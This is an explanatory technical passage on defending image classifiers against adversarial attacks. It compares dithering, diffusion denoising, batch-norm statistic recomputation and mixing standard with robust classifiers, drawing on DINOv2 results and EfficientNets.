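Newer filters damage clean images less than older ones, and their benefit may depend on the size of the network. These findings come from DINOv2, a family of transformers, so they may not hold for EfficientNets.

Floyd–Steinberg dithering rounds each pixel to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels that it hasn't yet processed. With three levels (0, 127.5 and 255), it rounds a pixel of value 100 to 127.5 and subtracts a total of 27.5 from those neighbours. The average brightness of a small area therefore hardly changes, although individual pixels change a lot.

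Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, tested this at 3/255 on image retrieval, where a system finds other photographs of the same building. The scores are mean average precision, which is higher when correct matches are nearer the top of the list. The attack, SIA, averages gradients over randomly altered copies of the image so that its changes survive filtering, but it was not designed for dithering.

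| DINOv2 model | Parameters (millions) | Clean | Clean, dithered | Attacked | Attacked, dithered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 | 84.5% | 77.1% | 0.6% | 72.0% |
| Base | 86 | 88.2% | 85.2% | 0.9% | 82.8% |
| Large | 300 | 88.9% | 88.6% | 1.6% | 88.9% |

Three-level dithering lowered the small model's accuracy on clean images by 7.3 points and the large model's by only 0.3. Larger models may be less affected by the dots that dithering produces. Adding a blur after dithering hardly changed the small model's accuracy under attack, but lowered the large model's from 88.9% to 83.2%.

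Belousov and colleagues tried an adaptive attack only on the small model. On PascalVOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, the model's accuracy was 94.9% without a defence. With dithering and blur, accuracy was 90.8% on clean images, 79.6% under SIA and 77.3% under the adaptive version of SIA.

That version was probably too weak. It reduced images to between 3 and 15 levels during the attack, but the paper doesn't describe it as including the blur. Adding the blur would be easy because it has exact gradients. When the attack used the defence's own three levels, it was less effective than when it ignored the defence, and accuracy stayed at 81.0% or higher. An attack that gets weaker as it models the defence more closely is unlikely to be near the worst case. The large model's 0.3-point loss on clean images is reliable for this task, but its robustness hasn't been tested against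 an adaptive attack.

Diffusion denoising adds random noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove it, with the aim of removing the attacker's pattern too. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, tested this on the small, base and large DINOv2 models. Light noise left clean classification accuracy within a point of the original. Heavy noise lowered it by 14.3, 14.6 and 14.0 points respectively, and lowered image retrieval performance by 22.4, 21.4 and 22.4 points. Unlike dithering, heavy denoising harms large models about as much as small ones, probably because it removes or distorts parts of the object.

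Here too, only the small model was tested against adaptive attacks. When the attack included the denoising step, accuracy fell to zero with light noise but stayed at 64.5% or higher with heavy noise. The attack used only one random noise sample per step, so averaging over several might lower the heavy-noise result. Denoising is also slow, taking 5.5 to 17 seconds per image in Guesmi and Shafique's tests, compared with 0.4 milliseconds for DRIFT.

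### Recomputing batch-norm statistics for blurred images

Filters can't restore detail that blur has removed, but a user can correct the shifted signals inside the network by replacing the stored batch-norm statistics with ones computed from the incoming images. This needs neither labels nor changes to the weights:

1. Collect a batch of incoming images with similar blur.
2. Run them through the network and compute each channel's mean and standard deviation at every batch-norm layer.
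3. Use these values in place of the stored ones to classify the batch.

In the earlier example, blur reduced a channel's mean from 4 to 1 and its standard deviation from 2 to 0.5. With the new statistics, a value of 1.5 becomes (1.5 − 1) / 0.5 = 1 instead of −1.25, so the next layer again receives a signal of the usual size.

In Schneider and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, the correction lowered the error by 9.2 points on the four standard blurs but by only 0.7 points on Gaussian blur. EfficientNets may gain similarly, but these figures don't establish how much.

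The batch has to be large enough, and its images should be blurred to a similar degree. B0's last feature map has 7×7 positions, so one image supplies only 49 values per channel, and neighbouring values tend to be similar. If half the images are sharp and half blurred, the channel in the example has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.1, which matches neither half. A batch that contains only dogs would also shift the averages for reasons unrelated to blur. A weighted average of the stored and new statistics reduces these problems but corrects less of the shift.

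Someone who uses blur as a filter could compute the new statistics in advance, because every image receives the same blur. This might recover some of the clean accuracy that B0 lost in Mukta and colleagues' test, but probably not much, given the 0.7-point gain on Gaussian blur.

The correction is unlikely to help against PGD. Zhang and colleagues found that clean and attacked images have similar statistics once the network uses the same scales and shifts for both, which leaves little to correct. The correction could also introduce a new weakness, because every image in a batch affects the averages, so an attacker could in principle alter one image to change the label of another.

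### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

Another way to leave the EfficientNet unchanged is to run an adversarially trained classifier beside it and combine their answers:

p = (1 − α) · p_standard + α · p_robust

Each p is a list of probabilities, one per label, and α sets the robust classifier's share. Raising α increases robustness and usually lowers clean accuracy.

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, found that this works because robust classifiers are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Here are two pictures of cats with α = 0.6:

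- The first picture is clean. The standard classifier gives "cat" 98% and "dog" 1%. The robust one is wrong but unsure, with 35% for "cat" and 40% for "dog". The mixture gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 24%, so the standard classifier corrects the mistake.
- An attacker has altered the second picture. The standard classifier gives "dog" 100%, but the robust one gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 5%. The mixture gives "cat" 48% and "dog" 43%, so the robust classifier prevails.

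Even if an attacker controls the standard classifier completely, it can favour the wrong label by no more than 1 − α. The mixture is therefore still right if the robust classifier's lead for the correct label, under attack, is greater than

(1 − α) / α

For α = 0.6, the required lead is 67 percentage points, and the robust classifier in the example leads by 75. With α at 0.5 or less, no lead is large enough to guarantee the right answer.

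This limit exists only because probabilities can't exceed 1. A network computes its probabilities from raw scores, which have no maximum, so if those were mixed instead, a fooled standard classifier could override a confident robust one. Consistent with this, *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) reports that mixing probabilities balances clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD better than mixing raw scores does.

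A fixed α is a compromise, since clean images need a low value and attacked ones a high value. Adaptive smoothing, the full method of Bai and colleagues, adds a small network, adapted from a detector of attacked images, that chooses α for each image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the mixture reached 85.2% clean accuracy and 38.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255. At submission, it ranked second for robustness among the CIFAR-100 models on RobustBench, and its clean accuracy was ten points higher than any other listed model's.

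An attacker can try to fool both the two classifiers and the network that chooses α. Bai and colleagues report using an adaptive attack in addition to AutoAttack, which makes their result more credible than results for filters tested only against attackers who don't know about the filter.

For EfficientNets, how much clean accuracy mixing can recover depends on how much the robust classifier has lost. L1 lost only 1.9 points in adversarial training, so mixing it with a standard L1 can recover little. The adversarially trained B0 from the same study is 12 points less accurate on clean images than Tan and Le's standard B0, so mixing could recover much more. But running two networks roughly doubles the computation for each image, a serious drawback on the small devices for which people choose B0.
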